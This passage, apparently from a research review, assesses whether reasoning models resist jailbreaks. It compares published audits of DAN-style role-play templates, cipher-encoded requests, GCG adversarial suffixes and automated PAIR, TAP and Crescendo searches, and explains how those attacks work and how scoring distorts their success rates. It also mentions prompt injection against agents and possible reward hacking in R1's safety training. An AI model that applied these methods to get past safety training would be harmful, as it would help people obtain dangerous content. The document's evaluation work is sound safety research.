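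Grok-3, a reasoning model, resisted only one jailbreak, while GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, resisted all but one. Reasoning was neither sufficient nor necessary to stop these prompts. The high scores more likely come from the developers' earlier work against jailbreaks. In 2023, before either company had a reasoning model, OpenAI was already countering shared jailbreak prompts and Claude v1.3 refused role-play attacks. The perfect scores for o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are therefore weak evidence of what reasoning added.

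The prompts also favored developers who had been patching the longest. Holistic AI names three of the templates: DAN, STAN ("Strive to Avoid Norms") and DUDE ("Do Anything and Everything"). All three date from the early days of ChatGPT jailbreaking, and DAN was more than two years old when the audits took place. Some of the 37 prompts may be newer, because the company has not published the full set, which it says came from its own data and from security research. Thirty-seven attempts are also too few to rule out a true failure rate of several percent.

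R1 did well on plain requests, giving two unsafe responses against o1's five. The other 25 of its 27 failures came from jailbreaks. In this audit, a template could remove a refusal that R1 would otherwise have given. Holistic AI also reports that after a jailbreak worked, R1 kept answering later questions without restriction. Many DAN-style templates are designed to cause this, and counting single responses understates the effect.

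Holistic AI used a broad definition of "unsafe". Lazzaro (2025), in *Anthropic’s Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most secure model yet*, reported for Fortune that it included pseudoscientific health advice, subtle bias in hiring recommendations and risky investment tips without a disclaimer. o1's five unsafe responses may therefore have been poor advice rather than help with a crime. A model that refused every request would also have matched Claude's score of 237 out of 237. Holistic AI says it included benign requests to measure how often models refused them, but the audits don't report those rates.

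Holistic AI later audited Grok 4. Its *Proactive AI Governance Could've Helped the Grok 4 Launch*, which SiliconANGLE (2025) covered that July, reports that 90% of 100 jailbreak prompts succeeded. Plain harmful requests led to unsafe responses 11% of the time in a milder set and 15% in a more severe one. Grok 4 evidently remained easy to jailbreak, but the drop from 97% for Grok-3 to 90% does not measure progress, because Holistic AI had replaced the 37 prompts with a larger set.

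### Three pairs of models

Holistic AI compared models that differed in almost every respect. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin, 2025) tried to isolate the effect of reasoning by testing three reasoning models alongside similar non-reasoning models. It used garak, an open-source tool that sends a model ready-made attacks and scores the replies automatically. The study ran 35 of garak's probes, which are groups of attacks aimed at a single weakness, and sampled each probe three times per model.

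The reasoning models had an average attack success rate of 42.5%, compared with 45.5% for the other models. Seventeen of the 35 probes were DAN-style role-play, and the reasoning models did no better than the others on those.

| Pair (without reasoning / with reasoning) | DAN success rate without reasoning | DAN success rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 26.0% | 26.2% |
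| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B / QwQ-32B | 26.1% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B / Llama-3.3-Nemotron-49B | 59.6% | 65.9% |

The reasoning models' small overall advantage (42.5% against 45.5%) came mainly from other probes, such as requests for malware and attempts to make the model output malicious web code. They did worse than the non-reasoning models on DAN, so the overall figures are not evidence that reasoning protects against it.

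The DeepSeek pair is the best match of the three, because DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and it shows no meaningful difference. The Qwen pair compares a general reasoning model with a model specialized in coding. The Llama pair compares a reasoning model from NVIDIA with a model of a different size from Meta. Differences of five or six points could easily come from these mismatches. Krishna and colleagues suggest that reasoning models sometimes rationalize following a DAN prompt because they are trying to comply with the role. That fits what *Self-Jailbreaking* describes, but success rates alone cannot confirm this explanation.

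### Why R1 fails 68% of one set and 26% of another

Holistic AI's 37 jailbreaks worked on R1 25 times, or 68%, while the DAN probes in garak worked 26% of the time. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap, even with only 37 prompts. The two tests also appear to use templates from the same period. The garak documentation lists versions of DAN from 6.0 to 11.0, along with STAN and DUDE, so its set includes at least the templates that Holistic AI names. Holistic AI's unpublished prompts could be newer or stronger than the standard ones, which would explain part of the gap.

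The requests inside the templates probably differ too. The stated goal of most of garak's DAN probes is to get the model to disregard its system prompt, and their templates are meant to switch off its safeguards for later turns. A probe like this can succeed before anyone has asked for something harmful. Holistic AI needed responses that its judges could call unsafe, so its prompts must have given R1 a chance to produce harmful content.

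The scoring differs most. Krishna and colleagues write that a reply had to comply fully with the malicious intent to count as a success. But for the named DAN templates, the garak documentation describes detectors that only search the reply for set pieces of text, usually the label that the persona is supposed to put on its answers. The two methods can give opposite verdicts on the same reply:

- If R1 uses the persona's label and then says something harmless, garak counts a success and Holistic AI's judges would call the reply safe.
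- If R1 gives dangerous help in its normal voice, without the label, garak counts a failure and Holistic AI's judges would call the reply unsafe.

The garak test produced the lower rate even though it doesn't require harmful content, which suggests that R1 often complied without following the format the template demanded. Scoring both sets of replies by both methods would settle this. Until someone does, 68% is best read as how often R1 gave an unsafe answer to Holistic AI's prompts, and 26% mostly as how often it visibly took on the persona. The garak figures are still useful for comparing R1 with V3, since the same detectors scored both models. Both sets of prompts are small compared with the 2,232 jailbreak templates in DeepSeek's own test of R1.

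### Named templates and role-play in general

By 2026, the named templates had become much less useful as tests. The current version of garak disables DAN 6.0 to 11.0, STAN and DUDE by default. It still runs variations on DAN 11.0 and a sample from a library of about 700 jailbreaks found online, which draws on Shen and colleagues' 2023 collection.

AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records a run with that library in which OpenAI's reasoning model gpt-oss-20b failed on 156 of 256 attempts, or 61%. Li and colleagues ranked the same model safest of 32 that year. Scoring probably explains much of the contradiction. For this probe, garak counts every reply without a recognizable refusal as a failure, even a harmless answer in character. AVID also records that Mistral Small 24B, which does not reason, failed on 204 of 256 attempts in the same test. The reasoning model did better,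 but a single pair of models from different developers can't show that reasoning was the cause.

*LJ-Bench* (Tseng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a stricter comparison that includes DAN among ten attacks on OpenAI's and Google's models. It uses 630 questions about 76 types of crime, based mainly on California law, with Gemini 1.5 Pro rating the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Among the OpenAI models, o1 and o3-mini were the most robust, but both came close to the maximum harmfulness score when a program searched for prompts that worked. Both models were already old by 2026. None of these 2026 tests covers the leading models of late 2026, so they cannot establish whether DAN has any effect on those.

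Role-play has held up better than its famous templates. It was still among the most effective techniques in Li and colleagues' comparison of open models. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote their own wrappers instead of using DAN, and these removed most refusals. A single wrapper also raised harmful compliance in the larger Llama-3.1-70B from 2.5% to 34.2%. In another test, a program wrote three role-play prompts for each of 50 requests. At least one of the three prompts worked on 46% to 62% of the requests across the three models tested. Those models and Llama-3.1-70B are not reasoning models. Qwen3-14B is the only model in the study that has results with reasoning on.

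Named templates are easier for developers to defend against. Shen and colleagues found that shared jailbreak prompts were long, averaging 555 tokens. A developer can collect such prompts and train a model to refuse them, or filter them out. The dramatic persona that makes DAN recognizable may also contribute less than it seems to. When Chowdhury and colleagues added the parts of their wrappers separately, adding the scenario to the reply instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points, and then adding the persona raised it by another 12.4.

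A scenario is harder to train against because novelists, historians and security trainers use scenarios for legitimate work. In 2023, Claude v1.3 resisted role-play jailbreaks but also refused harmless role-play. When Chowdhury and colleagues edited models' internal states to cancel the scenario's effect, harmful compliance fell, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 33.5 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and by 87.4 points in Gemma. A reasoning model could in principle do better by considering what the answer would let someone do outside the story, but Qwen3-14B's results suggest that this does not happen by default.

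## Encodings and ciphers

An encoding hides the harmful request, which a role-play template usually leaves readable. An encoded request works as a jailbreak only if the model can decode it and has not learned in safety training to refuse it in that form. In Wei and colleagues' Base64 test, GPT-3.5 Turbo could not decode the requests, so it looked safer than the more capable GPT-4.

A reasoning model can work through a cipher step by step, so it can read more ciphers, which gives attackers more to choose from. But if it decodes the request in its chain of thought, it has the plain text available before it starts to answer. A chat model without a chain of thought replies directly to the encoded text and may never write out the plain request. In OpenAI's published sample, o1 refused after decoding a request in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher. Other models may read the request and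 comply anyway, as Qwen3-14B did with most role-play prompts.

### How well reasoning models decode

*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) measured decoding on its own, with no harmful requests. The researchers encrypted 262 invented passages of private data, such as a name with a passport number, using nine ciphers. Each prompt showed three passages before and after encryption, and the model had to work out the rule and decode a new passage. An answer with even one wrong character counted as a failure. The table gives the share of passages that each of five models, out of the 18 tested, decoded correctly. The researchers modeled the "custom cipher" on OpenAI's launch demonstration of o1.

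| Model | Reasoning model | ROT13 | Atbash | Custom cipher | All nine ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | no | 26.5% | 7.0% | 0.3% | 6.4% |
| o1 | yes | 59.9% | 79.0% | 50.4% | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 32.4% | 14.9% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 73.3% | 58.8% | 24.1% | 25.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 83.2% | 75.2% | 5.0% | 45.1% |

R1 and V3 are again the best pair for judging what reasoning adds. R1 decoded more than twice as many passages as V3 overall, though it did much worse on reversed text (10.7% against 28.5%). However, the non-reasoning model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average of all 18 models, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview decoded less than 1% of the passages. Reasoning had the clearest advantage on the custom cipher, which no model could have encountered much in training.

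A jailbreak can set an easier task than *CipherBank* did, because an attacker can tell the model which cipher to expect. *Three Minds, One Legend* (Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that under those conditions o4-mini, a small reasoning model OpenAI released alongside o3, recovered at least 97% of the texts with eight of nine simple ciphers. By mid-2025, simple ciphers rarely stopped a leading reasoning model from reading a request, so any protection had to come from refusing it.

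### Refusal, failure to decode, and compliance

An encoded request can have three outcomes. The model refuses, it fails to decode the text and replies with something irrelevant, or it complies. Many audits report only how often the model complied and treat everything else as safe behavior. Suppose an auditor sends the same 100 encoded requests to two invented models:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
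|---|---|---|
| Failed to decode | 80 | 4 |
| Refused | 5 | 72 |
| Complied | 15 | 24 |
| Attack success rate | 15% | 24% |
| Compliance among decoded requests | 75% | 25% |

The weaker model complied with three quarters of the requests it could decode, compared with only a quarter for the stronger model, so its lower attack success rate does not show that it is safer. Its 15% rate is still a fair measure of what an attacker gets from it today, because a garbled reply is useless. But the rate will rise if the developer improves the model's decoding without changing its safety training.

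*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark, rewrites 440 unsafe requests in 20 ways, four of them ciphers. It counts a reply as fulfillment if the reply gives substantial help with the request, and as a refusal otherwise. A model that cannot read Morse code is therefore counted as refusing every request written in it.

The November 2026 audit *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues) ran these tests on newer models. VibeThinker-1.5B, a very small reasoning model, fulfilled 83.0% of the requests in plain English but only 6.9% in cipher. Qwen3-8B with reasoning on fell from 58.6% to 0.9%. A cipher can't have made either model that much more cautious, so most of the drop must come from the test. Taken at face value, the cipher results would make Qwen3-8B about as safe as Claude Opus 4.8, at 0.8%, and rank both ahead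 of GPT-5.5, at 4.7%.

Latif and colleagues warn against that reading. Their scoring has a second problem because they decode each reply before judging it, as SORRY-Bench does, assuming that the model answered in the same cipher. If the model gives a harmful answer in plain English, the decoder turns it into gibberish and the judge counts the attack as failed. Low scores on this test are therefore poor evidence that the 2026 models recognize encoded requests.

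Checking first whether a model can decode the text solves part of the problem. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) dropped ROT13 because none of its models could read it, and left Llama-3.1-8B out of its Base64 test for the same reason. The check works best on harmless text, because a refusal to decode harmful text can look like an inability to decode it. *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (2024) used harmless text to test GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash on ten ciphers. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 exactly decoded 99% of harmless texts in the Caesar cipher but 64% of harmful instructions. Claude could evidently read the cipher, so refusals probably explain most of the difference.

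### Refusing the request or refusing the format

Even a real refusal is ambiguous, because the model may be refusing anything that looks encoded. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, tested for this by sending harmless requests through the same encoding as harmful ones. They used 100 of each from JailbreakBench and calculated what they call the harm gap:

harm gap = (refusal rate on harmful requests) − (refusal rate on harmless requests)

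In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. When the researchers replaced letters with look-alike characters, it refused 99% of both. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the encoded harmful requests but only 30% of the harmless ones. An audit that sent only harmful requests would have ranked Llama first, although only Qwen still refused harmful requests more often than harmless ones.

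Zhang and colleagues also put unencoded text into the template normally used for encoded requests. The template alone raised Llama's refusal rate for harmless requests from 10% to 83% but barely affected Qwen's. The template can therefore matter more than the cipher, though its effect depends on the model. Yuan and colleagues found the opposite effect in 2023, when a role-play prompt with no encoding got past GPT-4 about as often as real ciphers did.

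All four models in this study are small and do not reason. With an open reasoning model such as R1, a tester can read the chain of thought to check whether the model decoded the request before refusing it. Testers of o1 and o3 can't read the raw chain of thought, so they need harmless controls.

### Protect AI's scans

*Protect AI's Assessing the Security of 4 Popular AI Reasoning Models* describes the security company's 2025 scans of DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The scans used the fixed library of attack prompts in Recon, the company's red-teaming product. *Protect AI's Qwen2.5-Max Vulnerability Assessment* describes the library as containing more than 400 attacks in six categories: evasion, jailbreak, prompt injection, system prompt leak, adversarial suffix and safety. Encoded requests belong under evasion, which covers obfuscation in general.

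Protect AI rated R1 high risk, with an attack success rate of 65% overall, 73% for jailbreaks and 71% for prompt injection. It rated Qwen3 medium risk, with a 67% success rate for prompt injection. It rated o4-mini and Claude low risk, although more than 100 attacks succeeded against each. Claude did better than Qwen3 in every category, and its rate for prompt injection was about 22%, which is 45 percentage points lower.

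R1's overall rate was 2.6 times o4-mini's, so o4-mini's was about 25%. Not all of o4-mini's failures were dangerous. Of the nearly 120 successful attacks, 43% concerned illegal activities and almost a quarter concerned political opinions.

The gap between R1 and o4-mini was widest for evasion, at 42.7 percentage points. Decoding failures are unlikely to explain it, because o4-mini reads simple ciphers almost perfectly, and any text R1 could not read would have lowered R1's rate and narrowed the gap. o4-mini must have refused many obfuscated requests that R1 answered.

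But the gap is weak evidence that R1 has a special problem with encodings. R1 was easier to attack with almost everything in the library, and its overall rate was about 40 points higher than o4-mini's, so obfuscation made little extra difference. Protect AI suggests that R1's safety training led to reward hacking and so did not generalize to unfamiliar attacks, but scanning the finished model cannot test that. The company does not say whether it turned on Claude's extended thinking.

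### Results by type of encoding

Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues report a separate success rate for each encoding. They first sent o4-mini 1,583 harmful requests from four public sets, using each of nine ciphers in turn. The table shows six of them. The last column is the success rate divided by the share of texts that o4-mini decoded. This assumes that an attack could succeed only if the model decoded the text.

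| Cipher | Decoded | Attack success rate | Success among decoded texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented for the study | 99.6% | 27.5% | 28% |
| Caesar | 99.6% | 27.2% | 27% |
| Atbash | 99.5% | 25.5% | 26% |
| ASCII codes | 100% | 18.8% | 19% |
| Hexadecimal | 100% | 15.8% | 16% |
| Vigenère | 44.9% | 15.2% | 34% |

Vigenère has the lowest success rate of the nine ciphers but the highest when failed decodings are excluded. The researchers put refusals and failed decodings in the same column, which hides this reversal. They dropped Vigenère from later tests because o4-mini decoded it so poorly. The last column is only a rough guide, since the texts o4-mini decoded may differ from the rest.

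No single cipher worked on more than 28% of the requests, but 81% of the requests got through with at least one of the nine. The researchers then picked 125 of the 296 requests that o4-mini had never answered and used them to compare three models.

| Encoding | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 0% | 0% | 52.8% |
| ROT13 | 3.2% | 0% | 45.6% |
| Leetspeak (letters swapped for digits and symbols) | 3.2% | 0% | 44.0% |
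| Caesar | 7.2% | 0.8% | 54.4% |
| Reversed word order | 16.0% | 1.6% | 56.0% |

o4-mini's rates are low by construction, because the researchers had selected requests that it refused. The comparison between Claude and R1 is fairer. R1 answered about half of the requests whatever the encoding, while Claude answered almost none. For these two models, the choice of encoding mattered far less than the choice of model.

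Claude could read the encoded text. In a related test with a single cipher, it decoded 98% of the requests and complied with 1.6%. When the researchers changed the prompt's layout, compliance rose to about 20%, although Claude decoded the text about as well as before. Its near-perfect scores therefore apply to these particular prompts, and another tester using the same ciphers could report a much higher compliance rate.

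### Familiar and unfamiliar ciphers

Models can easily read a well-known encoding, but their developers have probably trained them to refuse harmful requests written in it. Unfamiliar ciphers are harder to read but less likely to have appeared in safety training. McDonald and colleagues hypothesize that reasoning helps most against attacks resembling the training data, which would also predict that well-known encodings stop working first.

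The results only partly support this. Base64 worked on about a third of requests against GPT-4 in 2023 and on none of the 125 against o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, which is what we would expect if developers had trained against it. But the requests to o4-mini were chosen because it had already refused them. In the larger test, o4-mini resisted standard computer encodings better than letter ciphers. However, the cipher invented for the study worked no better than the Caesar cipher, which is about two thousand years old. R1 answered slightly more requests in Base64 than in leetspeak, which is less common.

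Familiarity may also be too broad a category. Zhang and colleagues tried a second encoding that, like their first, only changed how the letters looked. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of harmful requests in the first and 59% in the second, although it could read both. Mistral-7B could read the first but not the second.

Well-known encodings used alone no longer stand out as attacks on recent open models. In a 2026 comparison of 32 models, Li and colleagues named no encoding among the most effective techniques. But some of their jailbreaks come from SORRY-Bench, so failed decodings may have made the ciphers look weaker than they are.

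Better decoding should help attackers most when a model can read a cipher only by reasoning at length. Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues found that layered ciphers beat every older technique they tried on o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, and that these ciphers worked better on Claude with extended thinking on than off.

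## Optimized adversarial suffixes

An optimized suffix, unlike a cipher, leaves the harmful request readable and adds text that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. A reasoning model generates a chain of thought first, so its output no longer begins with the reply.

### The objective

GCG, the suffix search that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, treats a jailbreak as a numerical problem. The attacker chooses a target, which is an opening that agrees to the request and repeats it. The search then looks for added text that lowers this loss:

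loss = −log P(*y* | prompt)

Here *y* is the target opening, and the prompt contains both the request and the added text. If the model would open its reply that way 1% of the time, the loss is about 4.6. At 90%, it is about 0.1.

Zou and colleagues targeted only the opening of a harmful answer because most requests have many possible answers, and insisting on one complete wording would exclude others that the model might give more readily. They also wanted one suffix that would work on many requests, and a complete answer fits only one. The opening repeats the request because otherwise a suffix could produce a word of agreement just by changing the subject.

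Text consists of separate tokens, so the search cannot adjust it by small amounts, and testing every possible replacement would take too long. GCG narrows the choice by using gradients to estimate how a change at each position would affect the loss. Calculating gradients requires the model's weights, so outsiders can test o1, o3 and Claude only with suffixes optimized on other models. Zou and colleagues optimized a suffix on 25 requests for Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose weights are public, and it worked on 84% of 100 new requests.

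### What transfer rates can show

Zou and colleagues sent 388 harmful requests to five closed models. The middle column of the table below shows the success rate for one suffix, optimized on four open models. In the last column, an attack on a request counts as successful if any of several suffixes worked.

| Model | No suffix | One suffix | Any of several |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
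| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The 2.1% attack success rate that Zou and colleagues give for Claude in their summary is for Claude 2. The suffixes worked on Claude 1 almost half the time. Neither version was a reasoning model, so Anthropic evidently had other ways to make these suffixes fail. A low transfer rate against a later reasoning model is therefore weak evidence that reasoning was responsible.

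A suffix can also overfit to the models it was optimized on. In one of Zou and colleagues' runs, the loss on those models kept falling while the suffix's success rate on other models rose and then dropped. So when a borrowed suffix fails, a search on the target model itself might still find one that works.

### What a chain of thought does to the objective

In a chat model, the target opening is the start of the answer. In a reasoning model, the first tokens belong to the chain of thought, and the answer may begin thousands of tokens later. If *z* is one possible chain of thought, the chance of an agreeable answer is:

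P(*y* | prompt) = Σ over all *z* of P(*z* | prompt) × P(*y* | prompt, *z*)

No attacker can calculate this sum, because the model could write an enormous number of different reasoning chains. The search has to use a simpler target, such as an agreeable start to the reasoning. But an agreeable start no longer commits the model to answering, since it can still restate the request and refuse. This suggests that suffixes should work less well against reasoning models. The argument could fail in practice, because a model also builds on its earlier reasoning, so an agreeable start might still lead it to comply.

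Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, tested part of this argument. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason about safety, then ran GCG on it with HarmBench requests. They aimed the attack at the start of the reasoning because aiming at the answer would have needed too much computation. They expect an attack on the answer to be much less effective for the same effort, but did not test this.

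The suffixes produced some strange responses. In one pattern, the model wrote a harmful answer in place of its reasoning, then gave a safe final answer. In another, it began to agree and immediately switched to a refusal. Both fit the argument that an agreeable opening no longer determines how the response ends. In a third pattern, the model never finished reasoning and didn't discuss anything harmful.

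About 31% of the model's responses under GCG lacked the marker that ends the reasoning, compared with 0.1% under PAIR, an attack in which a language model keeps rewriting the request. Although the suffixes disrupted the reasoning, the attacks failed 92.8% of the time when the model closed its reasoning properly and 83.8% of the time when it did not. The overall attack success rate was about 10%, compared with about 18% for a version that had learned its safety reasoning by imitating R1.

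Kim and colleagues also trained a version with the same reward but no reasoning, and GCG worked on it more often than on the reasoning version. This comparison is the closest thing to a direct test of the argument, but it covers only one very small model and a defense the researchers designed themselves. Their scoring also favored the reasoning models. If a response contained a completed reasoning section, they judged only the text after it, so a harmful answer inside the reasoning counted as a successful defense.

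OpenAI has o1's weights, so Zaremba and colleagues could attack the answer as well. They recorded chains of thought from o1 models, then optimized part of the input to make the model more likely to produce those chains followed by the attacker's chosen answer. They used "soft tokens", lists of numbers that are fed directly into the model and need not match any real text. Ordinary users can't send these, so the test is closer to an upper limit on what a suffix could do.

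More reasoning usually weakened the soft-token attack, but its success rate approached 100% when the attacker had enough unrestricted soft tokens. The tasks were math problems, so the results do not show how o1 would respond to a harmful request with an optimized suffix.

### One probe, three pairs of models

The suffix results in *Weakest Link in the Chain* seem to contradict the argument. In two of the three pairs that Krishna and colleagues tested with garak, the reasoning model was far more vulnerable.

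| Pair (without reasoning / with reasoning) | Suffix success rate without reasoning | Suffix success rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% | 47.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B / QwQ-32B | 0.0% | 42.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B / Llama-3.3-Nemotron-49B | 23.1% | 0.0% |

All six figures come from just one of the 35 probes. The nonzero rates fit 37, 33 and 18 successes out of 78, which would mean 26 prompts sent three times each. Repeating a prompt adds little independent evidence, so these percentages are less precise than they look. The rates average 29.9% with reasoning and 7.7% without, but in the third pair the rate was higher without reasoning.

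Krishna and colleagues suggest that reasoning models try to make sense of everything in the prompt, including a strange suffix that a chat model would ignore. They did not test this, and Nemotron's 0% is hard to reconcile with it. DeepSeek's and Qwen's safety training could explain the pattern equally well. So could the requests themselves, because R1 may have been willing to answer some of them without a suffix. None of the 35 probes sends the same requests that way.

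Automatic scoring is another possible cause. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) found that judging a reply by its opening words greatly overstated GCG's success compared with having GPT-4o assess the reply's meaning. Searching for refusal phrases also worked badly on output that included reasoning, where a model may discuss a request at length before refusing. If garak's detector had the same problem, R1's and QwQ's rates are too high.

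The suffix also very likely came from another model, since garak mainly sends ready-made attacks. The chain-of-thought argument is about how hard it is to optimize a suffix against a reasoning model. A suffix taken from another model could work on R1 for a different reason, so these results do not refute that argument.

### Distilled R1 models on HarmBench

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested plain requests as well as jailbreaks in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*. They used HarmBench to compare five distilled DeepSeek models with four GPT models from 2023. The largest of the DeepSeek models has about a twentieth of the full R1's 671 billion parameters. The researchers could run GCG directly on the DeepSeek models but could test the GPT models only with suffixes transferred from other models.

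| Model | No suffix | Borrowed suffix | Suffix optimized on the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled, 1.5B | 34.4% | 32.5% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek distilled, 7B | 40.9% | 34.4% | 43.1% |
| DeepSeek distilled, 8B | 41.6% | 37.9% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek distilled, 14B | 41.6% | 36.2% | 35.9% |
| DeepSeek distilled, 32B | 40.0% | 39.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 22.2% | 38.6% | – |
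| GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 | 33.8% | 42.6% | – |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 20.9% | 22.5% | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 9.7% | 22.3% | – |

The distilled models answered 34% to 42% of the requests with no jailbreak, so most of their GCG "successes" required no attack. GCG raised the 32B model's rate by 15 percentage points. None of the other four models' rates rose by more than 3 points, and two of these models answered slightly fewer requests under attack than without it. The percentages are consistent with a set of about 320 requests, for which chance alone can shift a rate by roughly five points either way, so only the 32B result is clearly more than noise.

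Wu, Li and colleagues conclude that larger DeepSeek models are more vulnerable to GCG, whose success rate rose from 33% on the smallest model to 55% on the largest. But the rate on the 14B model was only 36%, so the trend depends mainly on the largest model. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* found instead that GCG was less successful on the larger of the open models it tested, which it attributes to a more complicated search.

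The overall HarmBench results understate how weak the distilled models' refusals were. A quarter of HarmBench's text requests ask for copyrighted text, which the four larger distilled models never reproduced, probably because they could not recall it. If this test used the same proportion, the 32B model answered about 53% of the other requests without a suffix and about 74% with one.

At least one column of the paper's results is probably wrong. The five DeepSeek figures for borrowed suffixes are identical to those for TAP, a different attack, and the figures for both GPT-4 versions are identical to those for PAIR. As published, the borrowed-suffix figures suggest that transfer did nothing against the distilled models but raised GPT-4 Turbo's rate from 9.7% to 22.3%. Even if those figures are right, the comparison can't show whether reasoning helps, because the GPT models in this test have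 no chain of thought and also come from a different developer.

### Tests on newer and larger models

Other reasoning models have resisted adversarial suffixes much better than the distilled ones. Protect AI found in 2025 that o4-mini was strongly resistant to the suffixes in its fixed attack library, although its written summary gives no percentage. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B allows a more demanding test because researchers can run the suffix search on the model itself. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* tested it with GCG and found that 4.0% of its responses to AdvBench requests and 12.3% of its responses to coding prompts were harmful, as judged by GPT-4o. Both rates were far below those for the Qwen and Llama models in the study.

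OpenAI's models may be resisting because of their safety training, their reasoning, or both. The best evidence on reasoning in a large model comes from *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), which tests instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads. It doesn't measure whether a model will answer a harmful request. The researchers optimized GCG suffixes on the small model Qwen3-4B and sent them to seven other models, counting only cases in which the suffix had worked on Qwen3-4B. The table shows five of the seven targets. A single-task suffix is optimized for one task, and a universal suffix for many.

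| Target model | Single-task suffix | Universal suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5 | below 2% | below 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B was 3 to 7 percentage points more resistant than the ordinary version. The difference between developers was much larger. Suffixes optimized on one Qwen model often worked on others, including a reasoning model, but almost never worked on GPT-5 or Claude. These results support what Zou and colleagues suspected in 2023, that transfer depends on how closely two models are related. GPT-5's low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well it would withstand a suffix optimized on a more closely related model.

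Attackers who have a model's weights can still succeed. *Claudini* (2026) attacked gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a reasoning model that OpenAI built to filter other models' inputs and outputs, using 40 harmful queries about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. The best older suffix method worked on 47.5% of them, and newly discovered methods on up to 80%. The filter only has to label a message safe or unsafe, and forcing a wrong label may be easier than forcing a detailed harmful answer. This could partly explain why these rates are so much higher than the 4.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. Li and colleagues' 2026 comparison of 32 open models also ranked GCG suffixes among the most effective techniques.

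None of the studies that report separate suffix figures ran the suffix search on the full R1. Its weights are public, but calculating gradients takes far more hardware for a model of that size than for the models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters that researchers have attacked directly. For the leading closed models of late 2026, only their developers could run such a search.

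## Multi-turn escalation and automated search

A suffix search like GCG needs a model's weights, but an attacker with ordinary access can also search, by having a second language model write and rewrite prompts. Audits often report this kind of automated search together with escalating conversations, under a label such as "multi-turn" or "adaptive", although the target receives different information in each. An escalating conversation drifts toward the harmful request, and a reasoning model could detect that drift. Automated search sends each prompt with no history, so the model can't detect that it has already refused 20 earlier versions.

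### What the target sees

Two search methods, PAIR and TAP, appear in many audits. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target model answers, and a judge scores whether the attack worked. If it failed, the attacker receives the prompt, answer and score, and writes another version. The attacker keeps the full history, but the target responds to each prompt "without context or history". The main tests ran 30 of these searches per request, each with up to three prompts.

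*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extends PAIR with a method called TAP, or Tree of Attacks with Pruning. At each step, the attacker model writes several variations of a prompt. An evaluator model discards the unpromising ones before they reach the target, and the best of the rest become the starting points for the next step. On a subset of AdvBench, TAP succeeded on 90% of requests to GPT-4 with an average of 28.8 prompts, compared with 60% for the best earlier method. Without branching, TAP's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%.

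PAIR's success rate also varied greatly between chat models. It worked on 73% of JailbreakBench requests against Gemini Pro and 48% against GPT-4, but on 3% against Claude Instant 1.2 and none against Claude 2.1. None of these models reasoned before answering, so Claude already resisted PAIR before it had extended thinking.

Crescendo is the usual example of escalation. In Russinovich and colleagues' automated version, an attacker model reads each reply and writes the next message, for up to ten rounds. If the target refuses, the program deletes the refused message from the target's history and tries a different one, up to ten times. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) used Crescendo with the same kind of deletion and made 20 independent attempts at each goal. Auditors' versions of Crescendo therefore include some search, and the target's history contains none of its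 refusals.

### Why reasoning might help, and why it might not

A reasoning model can review a conversation before it answers. If it considers where the earlier messages were leading, it may identify a goal that no single message states. It can also spell out a vague request in full.

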